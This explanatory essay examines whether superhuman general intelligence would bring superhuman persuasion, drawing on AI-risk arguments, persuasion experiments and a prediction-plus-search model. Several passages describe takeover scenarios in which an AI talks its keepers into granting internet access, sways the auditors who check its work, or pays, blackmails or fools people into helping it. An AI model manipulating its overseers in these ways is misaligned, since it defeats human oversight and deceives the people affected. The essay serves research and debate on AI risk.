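# Whether greater general intelligence brings superhuman social and manipulative skill

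## What is being claimed, and how social skill is measured

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous often assume that a system with far greater general intelligence than any human would also be far better than any human at charming, persuading and manipulating people. General intelligence is the broad capacity to learn, model and solve problems across many domains. Social skill is the ability to understand other people and use that understanding to get the response one wants. The link between the two could hold at every level of intelligence, or it could weaken past some point, so that a much more intelligent system gained little extra influence.

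The assumption matters because an AI running in a data centre needs people to do physical things for it unless it controls robots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI that cannot yet do much by itself might talk people into doing things for it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) calls superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. However, Linch now thinks this capability is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

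An AI can sometimes pay people instead of persuading them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website, Rentahuman.ai, where people list their skills and location and AI agents assign them tasks and pay on completion. The Decoder thinks the site is probably a joke, but an AI with funds could hire a courier without any social skill. Social skill matters more when the AI needs something people will not sell, such as the honest approval of an engineer whose job is to check its work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list people who audit AI systems among the possible targets of a system with its own aims in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

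### Three meanings of intelligence

Psychologists mostly study intelligence as a difference between people. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind the scores g, which IQ tests estimate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that an IQ score only places a person relative to a larger group. The scale sets the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually sets the standard deviation (how widely scores spread) at 15. A score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so no one could measure an AI's IQ as 1,000.

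Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use "intelligence" in a wider sense. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on their book's website, uses the word to mean whatever separates humans from mice. This species-level sense already includes charisma, the power to attract and move followers through signals of values, emotion and confidence.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence without reference to humans, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up an agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Environments with people in them take a great many bits to describe and so add almost nothing to the total, which means an agent could score very well despite having very poor social skills.

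These senses need different evidence. If people with high IQs were only slightly more persuasive than everyone else, that would count against a strong link in the human-to-human sense. It would be almost no evidence against a link in the species-level sense, since everyone in such a study has a human brain.

### Persuading, manipulating and understanding

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, and manipulation. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Deception is manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief.

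A charity fundraiser who truthfully explains what a donation buys is persuading rationally, while one who invents a sick child is manipulating. A fundraiser who tells only the true facts that favour the charity is harder to classify. Cases like this are one reason researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, a dispute that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records.

Writers on AI define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch uses the word for nearly all skilled social influence, including lying, steering attention, building relationships, founding movements, and changing what people think others are about to do (a general who believes that the other generals back a coup may join it). Linch excludes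 only unskilled coercion and unskilled payment. Because of these different definitions, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is "superhuman at persuasion".

Manipulative methods are not always more effective than honest ones. Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative cues in an AI's messages and found that their frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, because a very intelligent system could find actions that benefit both itself and its listener and then present the evidence for them.

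Social skill also has two parts, understanding people and influencing them, and it is possible to be good at one without the other. Psychologists call most or all of the first part theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game to separate it from persuasion. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. Revealing two particular facts will win the target over, but revealing all of them will lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader can sometimes see what the target knows and values, but otherwise has to find out by asking.

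The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, excelled at persuading the program when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. Humans did moderately well in both conditions. When the researchers replaced the program with people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the target's state of mind. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can persuade people even when the persuader does not plan around what they believe and want. Conversely, someone can read a friend's mood exactly and still fail to talk them out of a bad loan.

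### Correlation and persuasive effect

Research on whether intelligent people are more socially skilled mostly reports a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities vary together across a group. It ranges from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). If IQ and persuasiveness correlated at 0.3, people with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, would on average be 0.3 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness follows the usual bell curve, someone at that level is more persuasive than about 62 people in 100, compared with 50 for someone of average persuasiveness. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, in this case 9%.

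Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations near both ends of the scale. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so listeners' suspicions were almost no guide to how accurate the persuader was. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, had a squared correlation of 0.89 with how far attitudes moved, which corresponds to an r of about 0.94. This second figure compares the averages of 13 groups of conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual listeners, so claim density would predict the outcome of any single conversation much less well.

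Experiments on persuasion usually report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average attitude between people who met the persuader and a control group, in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with a policy at 45 on average. Half chat with a persuader and end at 55, and the other half chat about something unrelated and end at 47. The first group moved 10 points, but it would have moved 2 points without the persuader, perhaps because people answer a question differently the second time, so the persuasive effect is 8 pp. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the analysis also adjusted for each person's starting attitude. Members of the public recruited online as persuaders had an effect of 4.7 pp in that setting.

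To show the size of a shift of about 10 points, Simon compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and, after a chat with the barman, walking out lukewarm about it and still preferring white wine. An average effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone shifted by 10 points, or that one person in ten swung from one end of the scale to the other, so it helps to know how many opponents became supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues report this as well. They also measured behaviour in percentage points by letting people give away any part of a £1 bonus, where one point meant one extra penny per person.

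### What counts as superhuman

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, proposes four rough tiers of persuasive ability:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at the task in question, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The peak human level. Linch's examples include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, and Donald Trump on television and in tweets.
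4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the peak level in several important respects.

An AI that was to Clinton what Clinton is to an ordinary local politician would be well inside the top tier, which does not require hypnosis or an argument that nobody can resist. Other scales set their levels differently. In *levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the "ordinary human" level includes the best car salesman at the local dealership, whom Linch would presumably place at or above the professional median.

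Linch's peak performers each excel at a particular social skill, and we shouldn't assume that Kissinger could have matched Trump on television. Superhuman persuasion means persuading clearly better than the best human persuaders in the same setting, so a claim about whether machines can do this needs to specify the setting.

In a ten-minute text chat with a stranger who is paid to take part, the persuader already has the listener's attention and succeeds if the listener changes an answer on a questionnaire or gives a few pence to charity. A fast writer who knows a great deal has large advantages in this setting. A sale is harder because the customer can leave, can look at a rival's offer and has real money to lose. The seller must also get a hearing first, which Simon considers harder than persuading. Someone could therefore perform at the peak human level in the chat and still be worse at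 selling than the median professional.

Friendship depends on months of shared history and on favours given and returned. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A political career also involves opponents who answer back, allies who want something in exchange, and a reputation that can be ruined quickly. The same AI could therefore be on the fourth tier for the chat but only the first for the political career. Linch rates current systems higher for laboratory conversations than for conditions outside the laboratory.

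Even in text chat, the comparison depends on which humans take part. Hackenburg and colleagues tested champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparisons between primate species provide evidence about intelligence in the species-level sense. If species with larger brains deceive and manipulate one another more, then intelligence and manipulative skill have risen together at least once, in animals that evolved to live in groups. The same link need not hold for an AI, which has a different origin. Studies of people with different IQs provide evidence about the human-to-human sense, but the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one may be small compared with the gap between a brilliant person and a future AI. A weak correlation among people therefore cannot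 exclude a strong effect at higher levels of intelligence, and a strong correlation might not continue there.

Tests of emotional intelligence and theory of mind measure what a system can work out about people. The game with o3 shows that getting people to act is a separate skill, which controlled experiments measure directly. These experiments assign people to persuaders at random, so a large difference in the results must come from the persuaders or from how the experiment presents them. Experiments that compare weaker and stronger AI models come closest to testing the original claim, provided that the models do not also differ in how their makers trained them to talk. Research on voters and customers, much of it older than chatbots, helps show how much any persuader, however gifted, could change people's choices.

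Evidence from deployed systems covers the sales, friendships and votes that experiments mostly leave out, but it rarely includes a control group. A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret, because AI may be poor at persuasion outside the laboratory, few people may have tried to use it to persuade, or it may have worked without anyone noticing.

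## The argument that charisma is a product of the brain, and its critics

People who doubt that AI could gain much power often point out that the cleverest people do not run the world, and that charm and confidence seem to count for more. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People say that success takes more than intelligence, he wrote, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". He thought the word "intelligence" made them picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, when they should picture a human being compared with other animals. Early humans had no claws or venom, yet their descendants invented money and built spacecraft.

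The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) takes the point further in *Superintelligence*, warning against imagining a superintelligent machine as "a very clever but nerdy human being". He suspects that this picture comes from computers, which calculate well but don't pick up social cues, and from the people who are good at working with them. He lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that a full superintelligence would have. With it, an AI could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into giving it internet access, or persuade a state to adopt a policy. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, repeats the point about kidneys and adds that charismatic behaviour may come from brain processes outside conscious control.

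As a set of numbered premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Charisma and other social skills are things that brains do.
2. Other machinery could do whatever brains do.
3. Greater general intelligence makes a system better at these skills.
4. Nothing fixes the ceiling at the level of the best human.

The conclusion is that a machine with far more general intelligence than any person would have superhuman social skill. Critics mostly dispute that general intelligence would make a machine charismatic, or that a machine could be much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Few deny that a machine could have charisma.

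### Charisma in brains and in machines

Yudkowsky is right that charisma comes from the brain and not the kidneys, since a speaker's timing, choice of words and feel for the room all depend on the brain. But the brain also controls breathing, and nobody expects people who are better at mathematics to breathe better. Coming from the brain does not make charisma part of general intelligence or guarantee that the two improve together.

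Charisma also depends partly on things outside the charismatic person's brain. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that different words probably work for a big, frightening man than for a small child or a speaker listeners believe is an AI. Even if a machine wrote exactly the same speech as a general, soldiers who knew its source might not follow.

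The premise that something other than a brain could produce charisma is easier to accept. If the brain is ordinary matter, a sufficiently detailed computer copy of a charming politician's brain should be charming too, and Bostrom sees no reason to expect such copies to be nerdy. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a scathing talk about Bostrom's book, even the programmer Maciej Cegłowski treats the premise as one most people can readily accept. The exceptions are people who think a mind needs a soul, or who agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain relies on some extra quantum process. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. These arguments don't establish which machines would have such skills, or whether their makers would have to aim for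 them.

### Whether general intelligence brings social skill

Bostrom allows that an early "seed AI", a system able to improve its own design, might be strong in mathematics and programming but weak with people. He claims that a system good enough at improving AI could go on to build whatever skills it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. He describes those skills as within its "indirect reach".

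How fast an AI could learn to persuade people depends on what it could learn from. A computer can check a proof or run code in seconds, so an AI can practise on millions of problems without involving anyone. To find out whether a sales pitch works, it has to try the pitch on customers, or on a simulation of them that it has good reason to trust. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that superhuman mathematics will come long before superhuman persuasion, mainly because natural selection has already improved human persuaders so much. The commenter also notes that feedback on persuasion is slow, but is unsure about the guess because language models already seem able to write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

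Bostrom says it is unclear whether an AI could have some of the six superpowers for long without getting the rest. He imagines an engineering AI that designs molecules brilliantly and can do nothing else. But he suggests that such a system might not stay so narrow, because it might have to interpret what its users want, foresee how its designs will behave in the world and obtain materials. An engineer who can work out what a vague client wants already has the understanding that a salesperson needs, but not necessarily the influence. The policy game played by o3 showed that the two don't always go together.

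In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects more directly to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom stresses that a fairly small change in the brain made humans dominant, but Davis replies that much larger brain growth before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects the difference between a superintelligence and us to be like that between us and a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

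MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, argues that the gap could be far larger than the one between elephants and mice. Electronics could in principle run at least a million times faster than the brain, so a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. That would help enormously in research. In a conversation, the machine could consider every sentence at length, but the listener would still hear and think at human speed, and extra thinking cannot recover facts about the listener that nobody recorded.

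MIRI's reply also leaves open whether greater intelligence brings social skill. It lists five questions that Bostrom's case depends on, including whether runaway improvement in one ability, such as programming, would also improve others, such as psychology, or leave them far behind. MIRI expects general AI to specialise in some areas and neglect others, and sees no obvious reason why an AI's abilities should share a common factor as informative as g is in people.

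Cegłowski objects that a far more intelligent mind may not be able to persuade a less intelligent one. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and could spend his whole career studying feline motivation, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he cannot persuade it. An AI on a server would also have to talk to people to get what it wants, and Cegłowski sees no guarantee that a mind so much more intelligent than ours could think like a human.

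A cat does not understand language, which weakens the comparison. Hawking could not promise it anything, flatter it or lie to it, while an AI that learned from human writing can do all three to people. The cat still illustrates the difference between predicting someone's behaviour and being able to change it.

Davis adds that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, since anyone who seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage. He thinks such an AI could therefore be made to behave morally without much trouble. MIRI disagrees, because a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. On either view, a manipulator needs to know a lot about human life, which it would not learn from practice at proving theorems.

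### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in the species-level sense. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, the word covers "the whole package", including the ability to walk on the moon, aim a rifle and move a crowd to tears. If intelligence includes charisma, a machine that far exceeds humans in every part of intelligence must exceed them in charisma. This is true by definition, but the claim that a particular machine has, or soon will have, the whole package needs evidence.

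The argument goes wrong when "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. Suppose a company builds a model that outdoes every mathematician and programmer. Commentators call it more intelligent than any human, and someone concludes that it must also be a master manipulator. The commentators meant skill at mathematics and code, but the conclusion follows only if "intelligence" covers all mental abilities, including social ones. To justify it, we would have to know that training a system on mathematics and code also gives it charisma.

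MIRI comes close to conceding this when it says that the link between intelligence and power is "trivial" if "intelligence" just means a specific kind of power. Patel ran into the same difficulty when someone asked him what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is almost Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

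Stalin's example is a stronger objection to Patel's definition, as Patel applied it, than to Legg and Hutter's. Their definition averages performance over a huge range of environments, so success in one counts for little. Stalin achieved his goals in Soviet politics, but we have no idea how he would have done in a chemistry lab or stranded on an island.

Patel considers defining intelligence instead as skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes. The most powerful people do not have the most of this skill, and he suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with it than with height. He therefore doubts that AI systems gain much power by getting better at coding and other economically valuable tasks. But companies first train language models on a vast amount of human writing, including speeches, novels and sales letters, so a model they then train to write code may already contain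 a good deal of information about how people influence each other.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the wider case for AI risk. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass us relies on general intelligence, a broad collection of abilities. Instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve whatever goal one has, is the sense used in the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that the two claims cannot be combined in a valid argument.

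Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims, since it is hard to think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. That may save the case for AI risk, but it does not settle whether greater intelligence brings charisma. Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts an agent as more intelligent when it improves on at least one and gets worse on none, so an AI could become more intelligent by improving at mathematics while its social skill stayed the same.

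A defender can avoid the problem by dropping the inference from intelligence to charisma and predicting instead that AI companies, which are trying to build machines with every human ability, including charisma, will probably succeed. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argues that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people. The forecast is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect the abilities to arrive in a particular order. Altman expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, while the slow feedback on persuasion could be a reason to expect the reverse.

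### How much room there is above the best human

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote that he could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who won over even people with no inclination to join cults. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks the most extreme case seen so far is the limit. Socrates might have supposed that the world could never get colder than an Athenian winter, but it took careful experiments and theory to find the actual limit, absolute zero, at −273°C.

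Alexander also thought Hubbard was a poor choice of record holder. He pointed instead to Hitler, who joined a party with 55 members and became dictator of Germany, and to Muhammad, who founded a movement that now includes about a fifth of humanity, though Alexander was careful not to call Muhammad manipulative.

Alexander is right that a record is not a limit, and Cegłowski agrees with him about intelligence, noting that the cheetah once looked like the fastest thing possible but is slower than a motorcycle. But persuasion also depends on the listener's mind, and a better machine would still have to persuade the same kind of listener. The room for improvement on Hubbard might be vast or small. Hubbard's rivals for the record of most charismatic human also had help from circumstances. Hitler, for example, rose in a country that had lost a war and then fallen into a depression.

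A second reason to expect that a machine could be more persuasive than the best humans is that the great persuaders had different strengths. Someone unmoved by one of them may be easily persuaded by another, so a machine that combined all their strengths should beat each of them. Suppose three persuaders can each win over 30 people in an audience of 100. If the three groups have no one in common, a machine that could imitate all three persuaders, and knew which one to imitate for each listener, would win over 90. If all three win over the same credulous 30, the machine would do no better than any one of them. The argument is therefore stronger the more people differ in what persuades them.

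The machine must also be able to copy what made each persuader effective. Some strengths, such as a lawyer's command of detail, are easy to copy in text, but others belong to the speaker, such as a veteran's war record, which an AI could claim only by lying. Strengths can also conflict. A politician known for blunt honesty cannot also flatter everyone in a televised speech, though a machine talking to people privately could be blunt with one and flattering with the next.

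Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, writing on LessWrong, argues that the skill ceiling for persuasion is probably low. Tic-tac-toe has a very low ceiling, medicine and law have fairly high ones, and in chess and mathematics a tiny group dominates everyone else. He thinks very high ceilings mostly occur where the rules are clear and chance plays little part, whereas persuasion depends heavily on chance and its targets resist. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which suggests to him that they were the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Past a fairly low level of skill, he says, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

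The evidence from politicians is weak, because hardly any of them get to start again in a different country. Chance can also hide skill without limiting it. A single hand of poker is mostly luck, but the best players come out ahead over thousands of hands. The point about salespeople is harder to answer. If they succeed mostly by finding willing customers, a much cleverer pitch would add little, and a clever machine would gain more by choosing carefully whom to approach.

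Another reply is that Gietelink Oldenziel's conclusion holds for speeches and advertisements, which have to suit millions of people at once, but not for private conversations, where the persuader can tailor every sentence to one listener.

Katja Grace is more cautious in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She asks how much "headroom", or room for improvement above human level, each task has. Making forks has little, because forks are already about as good as they can be. Forecasting the weather much further ahead may also have little, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Contests have more, because a contestant only has to be better than the opponent. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she also describes a world in which people are only slightly more manipulable than we already know them to be, and in which advertisements get much better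 but people soon get much better at resisting them.

In experiments using text chat, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems reliably more persuasive than the human experts they tested. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive. Davis, Cegłowski and Grace all wrote years before these experiments.

Even if persuasion far above the best human level is possible, extra intelligence might not take a machine there. An AI might have a persuasive effect of 5 percentage points in some setting, with the first doubling of its intelligence adding 4 points, the second adding 2, the third adding 1, and each later doubling adding half as much as the one before. Its total effect would never reach 13 points. If the best human persuader manages 15 points in the same setting, the AI never catches up, even though every doubling helps and nothing sets the limit at the best human's level.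 All four premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs a premise about how quickly the gains shrink, which only measurements of actual systems can supply.

### Social skill and power

Patel mainly objects to the idea that power comes from outwitting people. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go, which reward strategic reasoning, give us the wrong picture of power, because real power depends on having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which he finds more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

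This objection mostly applies to a later step in the case for AI risk, since an AI could be more charming than any human and still hold no office. One reader replied to Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and suggested that intelligence contributes strongly to power, alongside charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. That seems right, though the reader treats charisma as separate from intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not.

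Grace likewise lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as advantages that an AI might lack however clever it was. In one of her imagined futures, AI systems are very persuasive speakers, but they cannot own property or vote, and almost everyone is suspicious of them. So they gain little power, though there is a constant risk that their speeches will move people to give them more.

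An AI might also gain trust without much charm. A forum comment, *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, argues that it could do so by visibly succeeding at many tasks and being useful to decision-makers. A minister who has taken an AI's advice fifty times without regret may need little persuading the next time.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's view that there is mostly an "efficient market for power". On this view, so many ambitious people are always looking for ways to gain influence that few easy ones remain, and people adapt to new tricks in a way that software does not. The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries, and that an AI could back several human politicians at once, then concentrate on those who made progress. These careers prove that a person can rise that far, but they are poor evidence of how often an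 attempt would succeed, since most people with such ambitions fail. Each failed politician would also give the AI's opponents another chance to notice what it was doing.

In some takeover stories, the AI needs very little social skill. Bostrom retells one of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs tiny biological machines, orders the parts by email, and then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing them. Bostrom remarks that every day people talk gullible internet users into following simple instructions, so this step takes no more than human ability, and the AI is dangerous because of its scientific skill.

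## Persuasion as prediction plus search

One version of the argument treats persuasion as prediction plus search, which makes it possible to estimate how much extra intelligence would help. In this version, a persuader predicts how a listener would respond to each of many possible messages, then sends the one with the best predicted result. A human fundraiser might rehearse three openings before calling a donor, while a machine that could predict the donor's reactions could rehearse ten thousand. The machine would need no charm apart from what was in the message it chose.

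### What prediction and search are worth

Suppose an AI has n candidate messages, each of which would shift a listener's attitude by a different amount. Let σ be the standard deviation of these true effects, and r the correlation between the effects the AI predicts and the true ones. If both follow a bell curve and the candidates are independent of each other, sending the message with the highest prediction beats sending one at random by an average of

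expected gain = r × σ × E[max of n]

Here E[max of n] is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. The winning message's prediction is that far above the average prediction. Its true effect is only r times as many standard deviations above average, because part of the high prediction is error. One standard deviation of true effect equals σ percentage points.

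With σ at 2 percentage points, the gains in percentage points are:

| Candidate messages | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 (perfect prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

At r = 0.3, searching 10,000 messages instead of 100 adds only 0.8 points. Doubling r to 0.6 while still searching 100 messages adds 1.5 points. To get the same improvement with r still at 0.3, the AI would have to search more than two million messages. Improving prediction therefore helps more than extending the search, and a very fast AI that predicted people's reactions poorly would gain little from its speed.

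The spread of true effects across messages, σ, limits how much better prediction and wider search can help. If σ were half a point, picking the best of 100 messages with perfect prediction would gain only 1.25 points over the average message.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of wide searches. Ten thousand rewordings of one argument are not independent, and may be no more useful than a handful of different arguments. A wide search also produces strange messages, and predictions about these may be less reliable. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) reports a similar problem with using language models to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. Predictions that looked accurate could collapse, or even reverse the true relationship, under new experimental conditions.

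In other ways the formula may understate what an AI could do. An inventive AI might think of kinds of argument that nobody had tried, which would raise σ. It could also choose among possible replies at every turn of a conversation, and the small gains might add up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a second model did this by picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

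### A limit that intelligence cannot remove

Economic theory limits how far any persuader, however clever, can influence one kind of listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a perfectly rational listener who knows that the persuader chose what evidence to gather for selfish reasons. The listener starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence, and updates it using Bayes's rule. The evidence may raise or lower that probability. But the average of the possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior, because a listener who expected to become more convinced should be more convinced already.

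Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that only half of these 60 are guilty, but a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts them all. The judge is certain that the other 40 are innocent. Across all 100 cases, the judge's average estimate of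 the probability of guilt still equals the prior, since 60% of 50% is 30%.

No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions per 100 defendants. The judge convicts only when the probability of guilt seems to be at least 50%, so more than 60 convictions would require an average belief above 30%, and the average can't exceed the judge's prior of 30%. A superintelligent prosecutor would therefore get the same 60 convictions as a competent lawyer who had read the paper. The limit depends on the listener's prior and standard of proof. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions.

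Real persuasion differs from this model in several ways, most of which help the persuader. Listeners often don't know how the persuader selected the evidence. A judge who took every incriminating test at face value would convict all 100 defendants if the prosecutor used a test that always came back positive. Real persuaders can also lie, hide results, offer payments or make threats, all of which the model excludes.

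Some departures instead make the listener harder to persuade. The economist Matthew Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective. This result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is.

Experiments suggest that most people are some way from the rational ideal. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, language models told only to be as persuasive as possible had a persuasive effect of 8.3 percentage points across a politically balanced set of 707 issues. People who updated perfectly from well-calibrated priors should not move so predictably towards whatever the persuader was arguing for. But attitudes to policies also depend on values, which the theorem does not cover.

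### How well language models predict people

The main evidence about r comes from asking language models to predict the results of experiments on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments and asked it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. They then compared its simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The correlation between the predicted effects and the 476 real ones was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data.

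We shouldn't put 0.85 straight into the formula. The 70 experiments covered different subjects, and predicting which subjects produce bigger effects is easier than ranking several messages with the same aim. Megastudies, which compare many treatments' effects on the same outcome, are closer to a persuader's problem. The published version of the research, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations for these megastudies were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

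In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so this error does not affect which message to choose, but it would matter to an AI deciding whether trying to persuade someone was worth the risk of discovery. Bickley also points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

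*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice between arguments. The researchers asked a language model and a group of people which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time. The model's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. If that figure carried over to attitude change, it would be worth about 2.5 points in the example with 100 messages, but it may not carry over. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that people's opinions of a message are often correlated with its effect on them, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily change more minds.

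Human persuaders are not especially good at predicting what will persuade people either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 advertising experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center, it was difficult to predict which advertisements would work, and campaigns did better by testing them. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public forecast how well seven messages would promote mask-wearing. Their forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects. A machine could therefore have an advantage over professionals even if its predictions had a fairly modest correlation with the results.

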